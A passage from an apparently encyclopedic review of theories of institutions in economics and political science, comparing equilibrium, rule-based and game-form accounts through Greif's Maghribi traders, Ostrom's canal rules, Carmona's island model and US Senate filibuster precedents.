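The model also implies that merchants who rely on individual punishment gain more from founding family firms than merchants who punish collectively. A firm that outlives its members can offer an agent a permanent position, which removes the risk of an accidental parting. In the figures above, removing that risk lowers the honest wage from 64 to 55 if only the victim punishes, but only from about 12 to 10 if everybody does. Italian families did pool their capital permanently, from the thirteenth century, and employed outsiders as agents, while Maghribi relatives usually worked together but kept separate accounts. Edwards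 and Ogilvie reply that scholars of the Geniza often write of Maghribi family firms. Greif answers that these scholars use the term loosely for relatives in business together, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a firm.

Finally, gossip about other people's agents is more useful where everybody punishes cheating. About 15% of the content of the Geniza letters concerns other traders' behaviour. Greif contrasts this with the Brignole, a Genoese family who never passed on the details of a deal to outsiders in their thousands of letters. But the Brignole letters date from the sixteenth century, when much besides expectations about punishment had changed.

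Greif traces the two sets of beliefs to culture. The Maghribis lived among Muslims, who held that each believer should put right any wrong he saw, and belonged to a Jewish community whose members considered themselves responsible for one another. They were also migrants who kept in touch. The Genoese, in his account, had absorbed a more individualist Christianity. He regards neither group as more rational. A Genoese who settled among the Maghribis would have gained nothing by founding a family firm.

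The cultural explanation is the least secure part of the comparison. With only two societies, any other difference between them could also be responsible. Edwards and Ogilvie note that European merchants also put pressure on one another through relatives and friends, as American businessmen did in the twentieth century. Greif also relied on different sources for the two societies, largely notaries' contracts for Genoa and private letters for the Maghribis. A contract is more likely than a bundle of letters to show a person in only one role, which may explain some of the gap between 71% and 21%.

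### How much did the courts matter?

In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie argued that the traders enforced their contracts mainly through the legal system. Traders registered partnerships, had their letters certified, and took disputes to Jewish and sometimes Muslim judges. Gil had concluded that nearly all the traders' business associations were based on a deed drawn up by a court, and he described Muslim authorities sending soldiers to make a debtor pay.

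Greif's first reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, reported that less than 1% of the documents' content concerned legal activity of any kind. In 2012 Greif went through the cases that Edwards and Ogilvie cited and found only four disputes over agency between Maghribis, all in Jewish courts. He also compared agency disputes with the estates of agents who died abroad, which by law had to go to court. The records contain 13 such estates and at most six agency disputes, even though each trader entered into many agency relations and could leave only one estate.

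In the final version of their article, published in 2011, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some of the traders had formed a network of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement. They now held that the documents could not show how important the courts were. Muslim courts used Arabic script, and people had no religious reason to put papers in that script into the Geniza, so records of lawsuits might be missing. Greif answers that many Arabic papers survive there anyway, that legal records are the largest group of historical documents in the collection, and that letters would have mentioned lawsuits even if the court papers were lost.

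Neither side can settle the matter by counting lawsuits, as Greif himself recognises. Few lawsuits could mean that agents feared the courts and rarely cheated, or that the courts were useless and merchants rarely sued. The courts' powers are better evidence. According to Greif, the Jewish court had no means of its own to make a defendant appear or to check an agent's report from abroad, and it awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments. In a case from 1085, a merchant in Alexandria sued a partner who had avoided him for about ten years, and did so only after hearing that the man was in Fustat. Traders also preferred formal friendships to paid agency, even though paid agency gave them more legal protection. This is hard to explain if they were counting on judges to discipline their agents.

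Later work on the letters supports neither side completely. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, found that the business community did help enforce agreements collectively, though not in the way Greif proposed. She had earlier suggested that when traders wrote of "our companions" they meant Arab Jewish traders in general, a wider group than the Maghribis. Goldberg (2012) describes traders using both gossip and legal mechanisms. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, drew on more than 200 letters to explain how the structure of the traders' network might have supported exchange. In a small-world network, most people deal within tight clusters, but a few links between clusters allow news to cross the network in a few steps. A trader's reputation could then affect his dealings far from home, even if not every trader heard about every dispute.

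The evidence best fits a mixed arrangement. Traders relied mostly on reputation to keep distant agents honest, and used courts for estates, debts and registering agreements. Courts could also make reputation more effective by publicizing misconduct and clarifying what counted as misconduct. This makes the Maghribis a weaker example of trade without law, and there is little evidence that the whole group ever shunned anyone. The equilibrium view is much less affected, because even on Edwards and Ogilvie's reading, a deed protected a merchant only if he could expect someone to act on it.

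### Does the model add anything to the history?

The economic historian Gregory Clark doubted that game theory had much to offer here. *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?* reproduces long extracts from his review of Greif's 2006 book. Clark says anyone can see that a lasting institution probably consists of self-reinforcing behaviour. His example is the Yanomamo men of the Amazon, who regularly raided other bands to capture women and avenge earlier raids. Something must have sustained the practice, but "we knew that, even if we had never studied game theory." He also complains that the theory can accommodate almost any outcome once Greif admits norms, esteem and fairness into it, along with many possible equilibria.

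Clark's complaint applies more to the general theory in the book than to the Maghribi model, which he called a classic. The model shows that a merchant who cares only about profit will refuse to hire a cheat if he expects others to refuse too, so the boycott doesn't require the anger or solidarity that a narrative historian might use to explain it. The model also connects facts that a narrative might record separately, such as the scarcity of Muslim agents, the separate family accounts, and the habit of trading on one's own account while serving others. And it implies that the threat of a boycott should fail against someone who no longer plans to live by trade, since he has little reason to protect his name among traders. In one of the four agency disputes, a trader sent his brother to Fustat with a large quantity of goods, and the brother became an alchemist's pupil.

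Some of these implications could have turned out false. If Muslims had made up a third of the Maghribis' agents, that would have been strong evidence against Greif's account, which is why he and his critics argued over how many there were. But he had studied the letters before he built the model, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The model also can't explain why the Maghribis reached one equilibrium and the Genoese another, and Clark's objection still applies there. Records of other merchant communities would provide a better test, if someone first predicted from their patterns of punishment how often their agents would be outsiders or traders themselves.

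## Institutions as rules

A historian could say that the Maghribi traders had an informal rule against hiring known cheats, without mentioning equilibria. Many economists describe institutions as rules in this way, largely because of Douglass North. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, North (1990) restated "the rules of the game" more formally as "humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". He later added the rules' "enforcement characteristics", which cover who enforces them and how well.

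North distinguished the content of a rule from its enforcement, but did not think that enforcement was automatic. Neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly have little need of outside enforcement. Merchants who traded over long distances relied on kinship, hostages and merchant codes. A modern economy, in which strangers sign complicated contracts, needs a state to enforce them, because people in a complex society have more to gain by cheating. In North's analysis, weak enforcement adds to the cost of trading, partly because a buyer who isn't sure of getting the goods offers less for them. Likewise, a slave owner supervises only until further supervision costs more than the extra work is worth. North argues that slaves therefore gained some control over their own labour, and that in classical times this allowed many to buy their freedom.

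The theory includes informal constraints because formal rules alone explain too little. North observed that the same constitution has different results in different societies, and that Japanese culture survived the American occupation after the Second World War. One of his examples is Alexander Hamilton, who wrote down the reasons for refusing a duel with Aaron Burr but fought anyway, because refusing would have damaged his standing in public life. Hamilton was constrained by how he expected other people to react, so an equilibrium theorist would describe the case in much the same way.

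### Rules for making rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage common-pool resources (CPRs), such as shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. In *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) sorted the rules people use into three levels. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as who may take water and when. Collective-choice rules govern how people make the operational rules, and constitutional-choice rules govern how they make the collective-choice rules.

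Suppose ten farmers share a canal. The three nearest its source take as much water as they like, and the seven further down want fixed turns. The farmers will adopt turns if a majority can change the operational rules, but not if a change needs everyone's consent. Their interests are the same in both cases, so nobody could predict the outcome without knowing the collective-choice rule. Greif and Kingston credit the rule-based approach with explaining how people select rules. It can also explain why people select bad rules, since those with the power to choose may favor their own interests.

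Higher-level rules are usually harder to change, which helps keep expectations stable. But there must be a highest level. Ostrom held the higher-level rules fixed while studying the choices people make under them, which is reasonable in a study of one canal but leaves open what supports the highest rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a country's ultimate legal rule, which judges use to recognise its other laws, exists only because judges and other officials share the practice of using it. The rule-based account therefore depends, at its highest level, on something much like an equilibrium.

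Ostrom also distinguished rules-in-form, which are written down but don't affect behaviour, from rules-in-use. The 1990 chapter defines institutions as sets of "working rules", which people actually use, monitor and enforce. By this definition, something isn't a rule unless most of the people it affects know about it and expect others to monitor and punish violations. The French trouser ban fails that test, so Ostrom and the equilibrium theorists agree that it isn't an institution. Ostrom's condition is stricter than theirs in one respect, because it requires common knowledge of the rule, whereas an established practice can continue as long as people correctly anticipate what others will do.

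In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005) defined institutions more loosely, as the prescriptions that people use to organise repeated interactions. Expectations still matter in her account. For example, drivers who move from Los Angeles to Rome already know how to handle a car, but must learn what to expect of other drivers at a junction.

### A grammar for rules

In *A Grammar of Institutions*, Crawford and Ostrom (1995) proposed a standard form for stating rules, in which a full rule has five components. The table breaks an invented rule for the canal into these components: "Farmers with a share in the canal must not open their gates during another farmer's turn, or else they pay a fine of 30."

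| Component | In the canal rule |
|---|---|
| Attributes (whom it covers) | Farmers with a share in the canal |
| Deontic (must, must not or may) | must not |
| Aim (the action or outcome) | open their gates |
| Conditions (when and where) | during another farmer's turn |
| Or else (the penalty) | or else they pay a fine of 30 |

Without the penalty, the statement is a norm. If it also lacks the "must not", it is a shared strategy, which only describes what the farmers do. Crawford and Ostrom count a penalty as an "or else" only if people decided on it collectively and another rule or norm gives someone the task of imposing it. A fine in the canal's rulebook therefore needs a further statement, such as "the farmer whose turn it is must report an open gate".

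The grammar makes texts easier to compare. Researchers can split two countries' water laws into statements, then count the duties that fall on farmers, those that fall on officials, and those that carry no penalty. Reformers can see which component they might change. Rules also appeal to reformers because governments can rewrite them. Wallis (2019), in *Why a Theory of Institutions cannot include both Rules and Norms*, remarks that a government might implement an agreed rule, while nobody knows how to change a norm, except perhaps through advertising and propaganda. According to the legal scholar Faundez, the World Bank embraced North's definition but was selective about his other ideas. North observed that the same laws work differently in different places, so his definition should not be taken to mean that better laws will bring better results.

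The line between rules and norms is less firm than Crawford and Ostrom's grammar suggests. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that, except in routine behaviour, one can always assume some "or else". A farmer who breaks a norm still risks a snub from the neighbours. Crawford and Ostrom can reply that nobody decided on the snub collectively, but the snub may deter more theft than the fine does. Their distinction depends on where a penalty comes from, so it doesn't show which statements influence conduct more.

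Crawford and Ostrom describe institutions as "enduring regularities of human action" in situations structured by rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. On this description, a rule helps to produce an institution but isn't one by itself, which is close to Greif's position.

### Informal rules that nobody has observed

Greif and Kingston's main criticism is that whenever people depart from a formal rule, the rule-based account attributes their conduct to an informal one, often with no evidence for it except that same conduct. If Massachusetts drivers slowed down next year, one could say that the unofficial limit had fallen, and no observation would ever count against the theory. North conceded part of this in 1990, writing that informal constraints mostly defy "neat specification" and that clear tests of their significance are extremely difficult to develop.

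Writers also use the term "informal rule" for very different things, from personal moral codes to norms a community upholds through reputation. The economist Oliver Williamson thought informal institutions take centuries or millennia to change, while Gérard Roland says they evolve continuously and uses this to explain sudden changes in formal rules.

The criticism that an informal rule is only a label for unexplained conduct is right when a scholar infers the rule from that conduct alone, but there can be other evidence. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed residents of Shasta County, California, about disputes over stray cattle. They almost never took legal action. They believed that a good neighbour controls his animals and makes up for the damage they do, even in areas where the law did not make him liable. People who ignored this rule faced gossip and then threats.

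Equilibrium theorists have a similar problem with beliefs, as Greif accepts. Saying that drivers expect the police to tolerate 75 mph explains no more than saying that the informal limit is 75, unless the theorist also explains why the police would tolerate it. The advantage of the equilibrium account is that it requires this explanation.

Greif and Kingston also object to treating enforcement as a cost. A firm's accounts can show how much it spends on supervisors, but not why the supervisors do their job. The economist Yoram Barzel's theory of the state has the same gap. In it, people create a ruler to keep order, but first set up a way to overthrow the ruler if necessary. Barzel did not explain what would make them act together to do so, writing, "I simply assume that such arrangements exist and are put into use."

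A list of rules also doesn't show how people will act under them. Krul argues that North's talk of rules and players relies on an implicit game theory, but that the approach is indeterminate because North never settled how rational the players are.

Leaving out the enforcers' motives can produce wrong predictions. Suppose that stealing water from the canal is worth 10 to a farmer and the fine is 30. The farmer whose turn it is can watch the gates at a cost of 1, and gets a reward of 5 for catching a thief but no other benefit from watching. If nobody stole, nobody would watch, and then stealing would pay. If someone always stole, the other farmer would always watch, and then stealing would not pay. In the only equilibrium, theft and watching both happen some of the time. The chance of watching, m, must make the thief's expected fine equal to the gain from stealing, and the chance of theft,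 s, must make the watcher's expected reward equal to the cost of watching:

30m = 10, so m = 1/3, and 5s = 1, so s = 1/5.

| | Chance of theft | Chance of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 30, reward of 5 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Fine of 60, reward of 5 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Fine of 30, reward of 10 | 1/10 | 1/3 |

Doubling the fine has no effect on theft in this equilibrium, because farmers then watch half as often. Doubling the reward for catching a thief halves the amount of theft. An analyst who assumed farmers would keep watching as often as before would have expected the heavier fine to end theft.

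Ostrom and Franz Weissing modelled farmers who choose whether to steal and whether to watch, and *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance* reports that the amounts of stealing and watching depend on figures like these. In the Turkish port of Alanya, another of Ostrom's cases, fishers take turns at the good sites. Anyone who takes a site out of turn is likely to meet the crew whose turn it is, and that crew has good reason to object. Greif and Kingston's complaint is a fair criticism of Barzel's theory and much of North's, but Ostrom's studies of particular places do explain what motivates the enforcers.

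### Defining and explaining

Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, defends the rule-based view by separating defining institutions from explaining them. A definition only has to distinguish one class from others. Hodgson gives the example of defining mammals as the animals whose females suckle their young, which leaves out lungs, brains and warm blood but picks out the right animals. Similarly, defining institutions as systems of shared rules distinguishes them from things like the age structure of a population, which also shapes a society but isn't a system of rules. How equilibria sustain the rules is then a matter for research and need not be part of the definition.

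Hodgson is right that a definition can be good without explaining much, since people can identify a mammal without knowing why it has warm blood. But his own definition is hard to apply without some explanation, because people can't tell a working rule from a dead letter without some idea of what would happen if somebody broke it. He requires rules to be in actual or potential use, to act as a real constraint, and to have some commitment from the community, so a declaration by an authority isn't enough. Whether the trouser ban constrained anyone in 2009 depends on what women and police officers expected of each other, which is what an equilibrium theorist would ask. "Potential use" is also vague, since a determined prefect might conceivably have revived the ban.

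Hodgson also argues that institutions can exist out of equilibrium. He thinks definitions should refer to capacities rather than behaviour, because a bird sitting on a branch is still a bird, and a firm is still a firm when its workers are on holiday. He adds that the crashes of 1929 and 2008 showed how far markets can be from equilibrium.

The holiday example counts against a definition based on visible activity, but not against one based on strategies, because a worker's strategy includes returning after the holiday. Greif and Kingston similarly call the impeachment of a US president regular behaviour although it rarely happens. The crashes were upheavals in prices, but traders could still expect one another to deliver the shares they had sold, and expect courts to enforce delivery. The conduct that makes a stock market an institution could therefore be in equilibrium while prices were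 not.

Hodgson's argument works better for periods of change. During the German hyperinflation of 1923, people increasingly turned to foreign currency, but the mark did not stop being money as soon as refusing it became someone's best choice. People take time to notice what others are doing. An equilibrium theorist therefore has to allow for institutions that are still forming or breaking down. But if most people would gain by abandoning an arrangement even if others kept to it, it won't last long once they realise this.

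### Rules that people need not follow

Wallis thinks both sides have too crude an idea of a rule, and defines institutions as rules that two or more people have deliberately agreed on. The people a rule applies to need not have consented to it. A couple's division of chores and a constitution are both institutions in this sense, so Wallis drops the distinction between formal and informal rules. The definition excludes norms, because they arise without agreement, when enough people see a pattern and conform to it.

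Wallis's main example comes from his own work on building sites. Union rules assigned nail-driving to carpenters, not labourers, but carpenters often let their helpers drive nails, and nobody thought this broke the rule. Wallis calls it a default rule, which an authority applies only if somebody asks, unlike a prescriptive rule, which it actively enforces. He argues that the rule works only because people don't always follow it. If a carpenter and his helper disagreed about who should drive the nails, the firm and the unions would side with the carpenter. Because both men knew this, they could start work without a long negotiation and later settle on whatever arrangement suited them.

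Someone watching a building site would see labourers driving nails and might conclude that no rule covered it, so one can't always infer rules from conduct. Wallis also claims that rules would be irrelevant for Greif and Kingston if people did not follow them. This is a mistake, since Greif and Kingston cite work on laws that change the terms of a bargain although nobody uses them, such as the widow's inheritance. The nail rule likewise strengthens the carpenter's position only because both men expect the unions to take his side. Wallis in effect accepts this when he says that the carpenter's authority would be weaker if the unions might favour an experienced labourer over a novice carpenter, which would change the expectations but not the text of the rule.

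In many American states, divorcing couples can largely write their own settlement, and a court imposes standard terms only if they fail to agree. Judges settle such disputes in fewer than one divorce in ten, and most people who marry don't know what the law says. Yet Wallis cites research by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers in which suicide among married women fell after states made divorce easier. He suggests that more of the people who wanted a divorce got one, and that this gradually changed how others thought about marriage. If so, a law can affect many people who have no beliefs about it, provided that lawyers and judges do. This is a problem for Ostrom's condition that most of the people affected must know of a rule, but less of one for the equilibrium view, which requires people to have expectations about conduct but not to know the law behind it.

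Wallis's idea of agreement is hard to apply at the highest level. The US Constitution doesn't say that the Supreme Court may strike down laws. Wallis attributes this power to explicit agreements that people have reached and contested over two centuries, but these agreements are hard to distinguish from a shared expectation that officials will accept the Court's rulings. He also grants that a whole society's arrangements must be self-enforcing, because nobody outside the society can enforce them.

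### A rule that half the people obey

Suppose a town council requires owners to keep their dogs on a lead in the park. Everyone knows the rule, and on a typical day half the owners there obey it. For North, it is a formal rule with weak enforcement, and so one of the town's institutions. Hodgson would agree as long as the rule constrains some of the owners. Ostrom would ask when the owners expect to meet a warden. If wardens come only at weekends and the owners know this, the rule-in-use may be "keep your dog on a lead at weekends". For Wallis, the council's decision is enough to make the rule an institution, even if the council uses it only as a default. In that case, owners of placid dogs can let them loose, but if a dog bites someone, the rule may determine who has to pay.

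An equilibrium theorist would ask why each owner obeys. Perhaps 40 of the 50 obedient owners have nervous dogs and would use a lead anyway, while the other ten are afraid of a fine. The rule then affects only those ten, who obey because they expect a warden to fine them and the warden has a reason to do it. If the council stopped paying wardens, the ten would soon let their dogs loose. Forty dogs would still be on leads, as the rule requires, but on this view the rule would no longer be an institution.

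## Institutions as a given part of the situation

An owner deciding whether to let her dog loose in the park cannot change the council's rule or the wardens' habits that afternoon. Several theorists treat institutions as fixed in this way. They make the institution part of the game before anyone moves and then work out what people will do.

### Procedures and their outcomes

Shepsle explains the idea with an election. Two candidates each announce a policy between 0 and 1, each voter picks a candidate or abstains, and the candidate with more votes wins. This is only a game form, because it leaves out what the players want. Suppose the candidates want to win, and five voters, whose favorite policies are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, each vote for the nearer candidate. A candidate who announces 0.4, the median voter's favorite, cannot lose, since an opponent on either side attracts at most two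 voters. In the Nash equilibrium both candidates announce 0.4 and chance decides the winner.

The outcome depends on the procedure as well as the preferences, as it did for the farmers who shared a canal. Suppose the same five people sit on a committee, the current policy is 0.6, and any change needs four votes. Three members want a lower figure and two want a higher one, so the policy stays at 0.6. If three votes were enough, the committee could move it to 0.4, and no other proposal could then win.

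Shepsle calls a result of this kind a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning an outcome that is stable given both the procedure and people's preferences. The term comes from his 1979 paper on legislatures, which focused on committees, their jurisdictions and the limits on amendments. These matter most when legislators decide several things at once. Suppose three legislators are setting budgets for roads and schools, and each prefers the package closest to his or her ideal. The table shows how far three packages are from each legislator's ideal.

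| Package (roads, schools) | From A's ideal (2, 8) | From B's ideal (5, 2) | From C's ideal (8, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| (6, 4) | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| (7, 6) | 5.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

B and C prefer (6, 4) to (5, 5), A and C prefer (7, 6) to (6, 4), and A and B prefer (5, 5) to (7, 6). If they vote on whole packages of roads and schools spending, majorities can cycle among these three forever. But suppose one committee handles roads, another handles schools, and members can propose changes to only one budget at a time. Starting from (5, 5), A wants to spend less on roads and C wants to spend more, but B wants exactly 5, so neither can find a majority. The schools budget is stable for the same reason, with C in the middle. The package is now stable even though preferences haven't changed, and B and C would still replace it with (6, 4) if the procedure let them.

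This kind of analysis is useful even to someone who thinks people choose their procedures, because people can't choose sensibly without knowing what each procedure would lead to. Shepsle's *Rule Breaking and Political Imagination* quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who compared North's institutions to prices in a competitive market because individuals can respond to them in different ways but can't change them.

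### Hurwicz's game forms and the two uses of "environment"

Shepsle asked what a given procedure would produce, whereas Hurwicz started from a desired result and asked whether any procedure could produce it. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) traces Hurwicz's work to a debate about socialism, over whether a central planner could gather information scattered among many people and use it efficiently. To compare procedures that did not yet exist, Hurwicz needed to hold everything else constant. He therefore began, in 1962, by dividing an economy into an environment (people's preferences, resources and technology) and a mechanism (the part that people can design).

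Hurwicz later expressed mechanisms as game forms, in which an outcome function assigns a physical result to every combination of strategies. In Hurwicz's example, the outcome of the 2000 US presidential election was that George W. Bush won, while the payoffs were how people felt about it. If voters had come to like Bush more, the payoffs would have changed but the game form would not. Legislation can change the payoffs only indirectly, by changing the game form.

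*Institutions as Families of Game Forms* (Hurwicz, 1996) treats an institution as a whole family of game forms. For example, a law that requires public contracts to go to the lowest sealed bid does not specify how long the bidding lasts or who may take part, so many game forms satisfy it.

The word "environment" has two uses in this debate. In the everyday sense, a shopkeeper's environment includes tax law and the courts, because she has to take them as given. Hurwicz's sense excludes them, because people can redesign them, but includes the climate, the available technology and her own tastes. The claim that institutions are part of the environment is therefore trivially true in the everyday sense and contradictory in Hurwicz's.

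Shepsle calls the setting in which people choose and maintain their rules the "primal environment", which is closer to Hurwicz's use. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) lists its contents, including population size, land, climate, and who has guns, votes or money. Votes and money are odd inclusions, since both exist only under some institution. The line between what is given and what people have made depends partly on how far back the analyst starts.

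An outcome function can also combine physical and human causes. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Once installed, the device imposes the penalty without a guard. Social Security, by contrast, needs people to check claims, collect the money and pay it out. Hurwicz called all the work that makes an outcome function effective "genuine implementation". Simply pairing "retire at 65" with "receive a pension" in an outcome function assumes that this work gets done.

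### Other people's strategies as a rule

Carmona (2002), in *On the Notion of Social Institutions*, tried to connect Hurwicz's game forms with the equilibrium view by separating these two kinds of cause. Carmona's environment has two parts. One is a stochastic game, which is a repeated game whose payoffs can change from round to round, through chance or through what the players have done. The other is a physical outcome function P, which turns the actions a of all the players into an outcome according to the laws of physics. A player's payoff is then

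vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(P(a)),

where uᵢ measures how much player i values each outcome. The players include officials as well as citizens. Everything else about the society lies in their strategies, and Carmona defines an institution as a family of strategies, each of which lays down what every member of the society would do in every situation.

Now take one player, i, and suppose that everyone else keeps to the strategies in σ. Each strategy sᵢ that i might adopt leads to a definite outcome (or, if chance plays a part, to definite odds), which can be written Oᵢ(sᵢ). Carmona calls Oᵢ the outcome function that σ induces for that player. In this notation, σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative sᵢ,

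uᵢ(Oᵢ(σᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Oᵢ(sᵢ)).

Suppose a taxpayer who earns 100 keeps 80 if she pays her tax and 60 if she refuses, because collectors and judges will then take the tax and a fine. To her, "refuse and keep 60" is a fact about the world, like "drop a plate and it breaks", even though it consists entirely of what the collectors and judges plan to do. Carmona concludes that North and Schotter were both right, from different points of view, because the analyst sees strategies while the players see rules that shape their dealings.

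Unlike a law of nature, an induced outcome function gives the results only when a single player departs from σ. It covers the case where one taxpayer refuses to pay and the collectors come, but not the case where a million people refuse together and the collectors may be unable to cope. Carmona therefore calls it a partial outcome function and points out that it is enough to test for a Nash equilibrium.

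### The island

Carmona illustrates the approach with an island of three inhabitants. A northern farmer harvests three loaves in odd periods and a southern farmer harvests three in even periods. A guardian grows nothing but is strong enough to impose any division of the bread, or to kill. Nobody can store bread. A farmer who eats c loaves in a period gets a utility of √c, so the third loaf adds less than the first. The guardian gets a utility of 1 in any period when he eats at least one loaf and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.95.

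If each farmer eats his own harvest, he gets √3, or about 1.73, in one period and nothing in the next. The discounted averages are

North: √3/(1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89, South: 0.95 × √3/(1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.84.

The southern farmer does slightly worse because he has to wait a period for his first harvest. If the two farmers and the guardian each eat one loaf in every period, each farmer gets √1 = 1. Both farmers are better off even after feeding the guardian. Each now eats one loaf per period instead of an average of one and a half, but they value regular meals more than alternate feasts and fasts.

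Carmona compares two ways of securing equal shares. In the first, the guardian kills any farmer who departs from equal shares. A model that left out the guardian and treated "whoever cheats will die" as a fixed rule would predict that the farmers share. But if one farmer died, there would be bread only in alternate periods and the guardian's average would fall from 1 to about 0.5, so he would prefer to let the cheat live. Strictly speaking, the arrangement is still a Nash equilibrium, because while the farmers believe the threat, nobody cheats and the guardian never has to kill. Carmona concludes from the guardian's preference that it is not one, but the guardian's threat only fails subgame perfection, like the owner's empty threat to punish a thief.

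In the second arrangement, the guardian responds to cheating by imposing equal shares from then on. This leaves him no worse off, and Carmona calls it an equilibrium. Under Carmona's timing, however, a farmer could keep all three loaves once, gain √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73, and still receive a loaf in every later period as before. To deter this, the guardian has to do slightly more. If he also leaves the cheat without bread in the next period, the cheat loses 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, which is more than the gain, and the guardian still eats. The guardian is willing to impose this punishment, so it can deter cheating where a death sentence cannot.

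Comparing the guardian's arrangement with no sharing at all overstates his benefit, though. If he left the island, each farmer could keep two loaves of his own harvest and give one to the other. Their averages would be about 1.21 and 1.20, and the threat to stop sharing would be enough to make both keep the bargain.

### Institutions that are not equilibria

Schotter defines an institution as an equilibrium, but Carmona does not require it to be one. He defines a legal code as the set of all strategies under which certain people punish certain acts, whatever everyone does within the law. The code is an equilibrium institution if at least one strategy in the set is an equilibrium. If none is, the code is still an institution, but nobody should expect it to last. For example, the code "the guardian kills cheats" contains no equilibrium if threats must be credible, because the guardian always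 does better by sparing a cheat while both farmers are alive.

A practical advantage of Carmona's definition is that a reformer can describe a proposed institution and then ask whether it could survive. Under Schotter's definition, a proposal that could not survive was never an institution. Under Carmona's, a statute prevails as an institution in a society only if people's actual strategies belong to the set of strategies that defines it. If no police officer in 2009 planned to stop women who wore trousers, the French ban did not prevail, even though one can describe a set of strategies in which it would have.

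Hurwicz, who sat on Carmona's dissertation committee, did not accept that an infinitely repeated game is general enough to include mechanism design. Carmona reports that Hurwicz also saw no contradiction to resolve, because the two approaches model different ways institutions emerge. Institutions in the repeated game tend to emerge from the players' own interactions, while those in mechanism design come from outside or from a sequence of games that different groups play.

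The US Constitution fits Hurwicz's description better than the island does, because a small group of delegates wrote it in 1787 for a much larger population. Carmona could reply that delegates and citizens were all players in one long game. That is true in principle, but nobody could have written that game down. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that much of the delegates' argument was about which outcomes a given set of rules would produce, not which outcomes were best. The delegates also could not list all the actions that future politicians might take. This is a difficulty for Hurwicz's approach too, since a game form also has to specify the possible actions and their results. *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) develops a notation in which the outcome of one game can be another game, which suits Hurwicz's picture of lawmakers setting the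 rules for others.

Carmona concedes that taking outcome functions as given is sometimes more natural, much as a study of pollution inspectors can leave out the treasury clerks who pay them. The example of the island's guardian shows the risk of doing so.

### When the players can change the rules

Shepsle later came to think that the 1979 approach did little to explain where rules come from, why they last, or what happens when people break them. Shepsle recalls childhood baseball games beside a creek, in which a ball hit into the water allowed the runner only one extra base. On some days, the child who had brought the bat and ball might insist that such a hit count as a home run, and the others would give in to keep the game going. Shepsle calls rules an equilibrium institution when they last because nobody with the power to change them wants to. A structure-induced equilibrium, by contrast,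 is an outcome that people reach under rules they are already following.

The US Senate shows why the difference matters. Under its Rule XXII, ending debate on a bill takes three-fifths of all senators, which is 60 when every seat is filled. A minority can therefore block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of the senators present and voting. Under Rule V, the rules continue from one Congress to the next unless senators change them in the prescribed way. If these rules were a fixed game form, a majority of 56 could not lower the three-fifths threshold.

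But the Constitution allows each chamber to determine its own rules. Shepsle imagines a majority leader who announces, on the first day of a new Congress, that the Senate is a new body and may adopt new rules by a simple majority. The minority leader objects that this violates Rule V. The presiding officer refers the objection to the senators, and a majority votes to set it aside and then passes the new rules. At each step, the people the rule is supposed to restrain make the decision.

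Something similar happened in 1975, when reformers wanted to make it easier to end debate. Their motion required the Senate to vote on it without further debate. Senator James Allen asked how this requirement could apply before the Senate had adopted the motion. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who was presiding, went ahead anyway, on the ground that a majority had already voted down an objection to the procedure. A compromise then set the threshold for ending debate at three-fifths for ordinary business but kept it at two-thirds for changes to the rules.

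In January 1890, Democrats in the House of Representatives tried to stop a vote by refusing to answer to their names, so that too few members would count as present. Speaker Thomas Reed had the doors locked and told the clerk to count the silent Democrats anyway. No standing rule allowed this, but a majority backed Reed, and two weeks later the House wrote the practice into its rules.

In 2013, Senate Democrats stopped the minority from filibustering most nominations by voting to overturn the presiding officer's ruling that ending debate still took three-fifths. Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Neither majority amended the wording of Rule XXII, which makes no exception for nominations. But a simple majority can now end debate on them, because senators expect the presiding officer and the majority to follow the new precedents. A game form based on the printed rule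 would therefore have the wrong voting threshold for nominations.

The 60-vote threshold has survived for most bills. In August 2026, Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported that President Trump wanted Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster for legislation to pass a voter ID bill. The threshold was still in place in December, when Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, described the choice facing the incoming majority. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, too few to end a filibuster but enough to override the 60-vote rule. They disagree about whether to do so. According to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), they are considering five approaches, and the president's veto could make even the most sweeping ineffective until 2029.

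A single senator can no more change the 60-vote threshold than a dog owner can change the lead rule, but a majority acting together can change it. The usual test for a Nash equilibrium is too weak here because it considers only one player's departure at a time. Suppose all 56 Democrats, a majority of the Senate, wanted to abolish the threshold, but each expected the others to vote to keep it. No single vote would change the result, so keeping the threshold would still be a Nash equilibrium. Shepsle therefore also asks whether any coalition large enough to break or change the rule would gain by doing so. In the budget example, B and C both prefer (6, 4). If two votes are enough to suspend the procedure, they are such a coalition, and (5, 5) is stable only while they are willing to respect the procedure. They might respect it because they value it on other occasions, as many senators value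 the filibuster when they are in the minority or don't know which future bills an easier rule would help.

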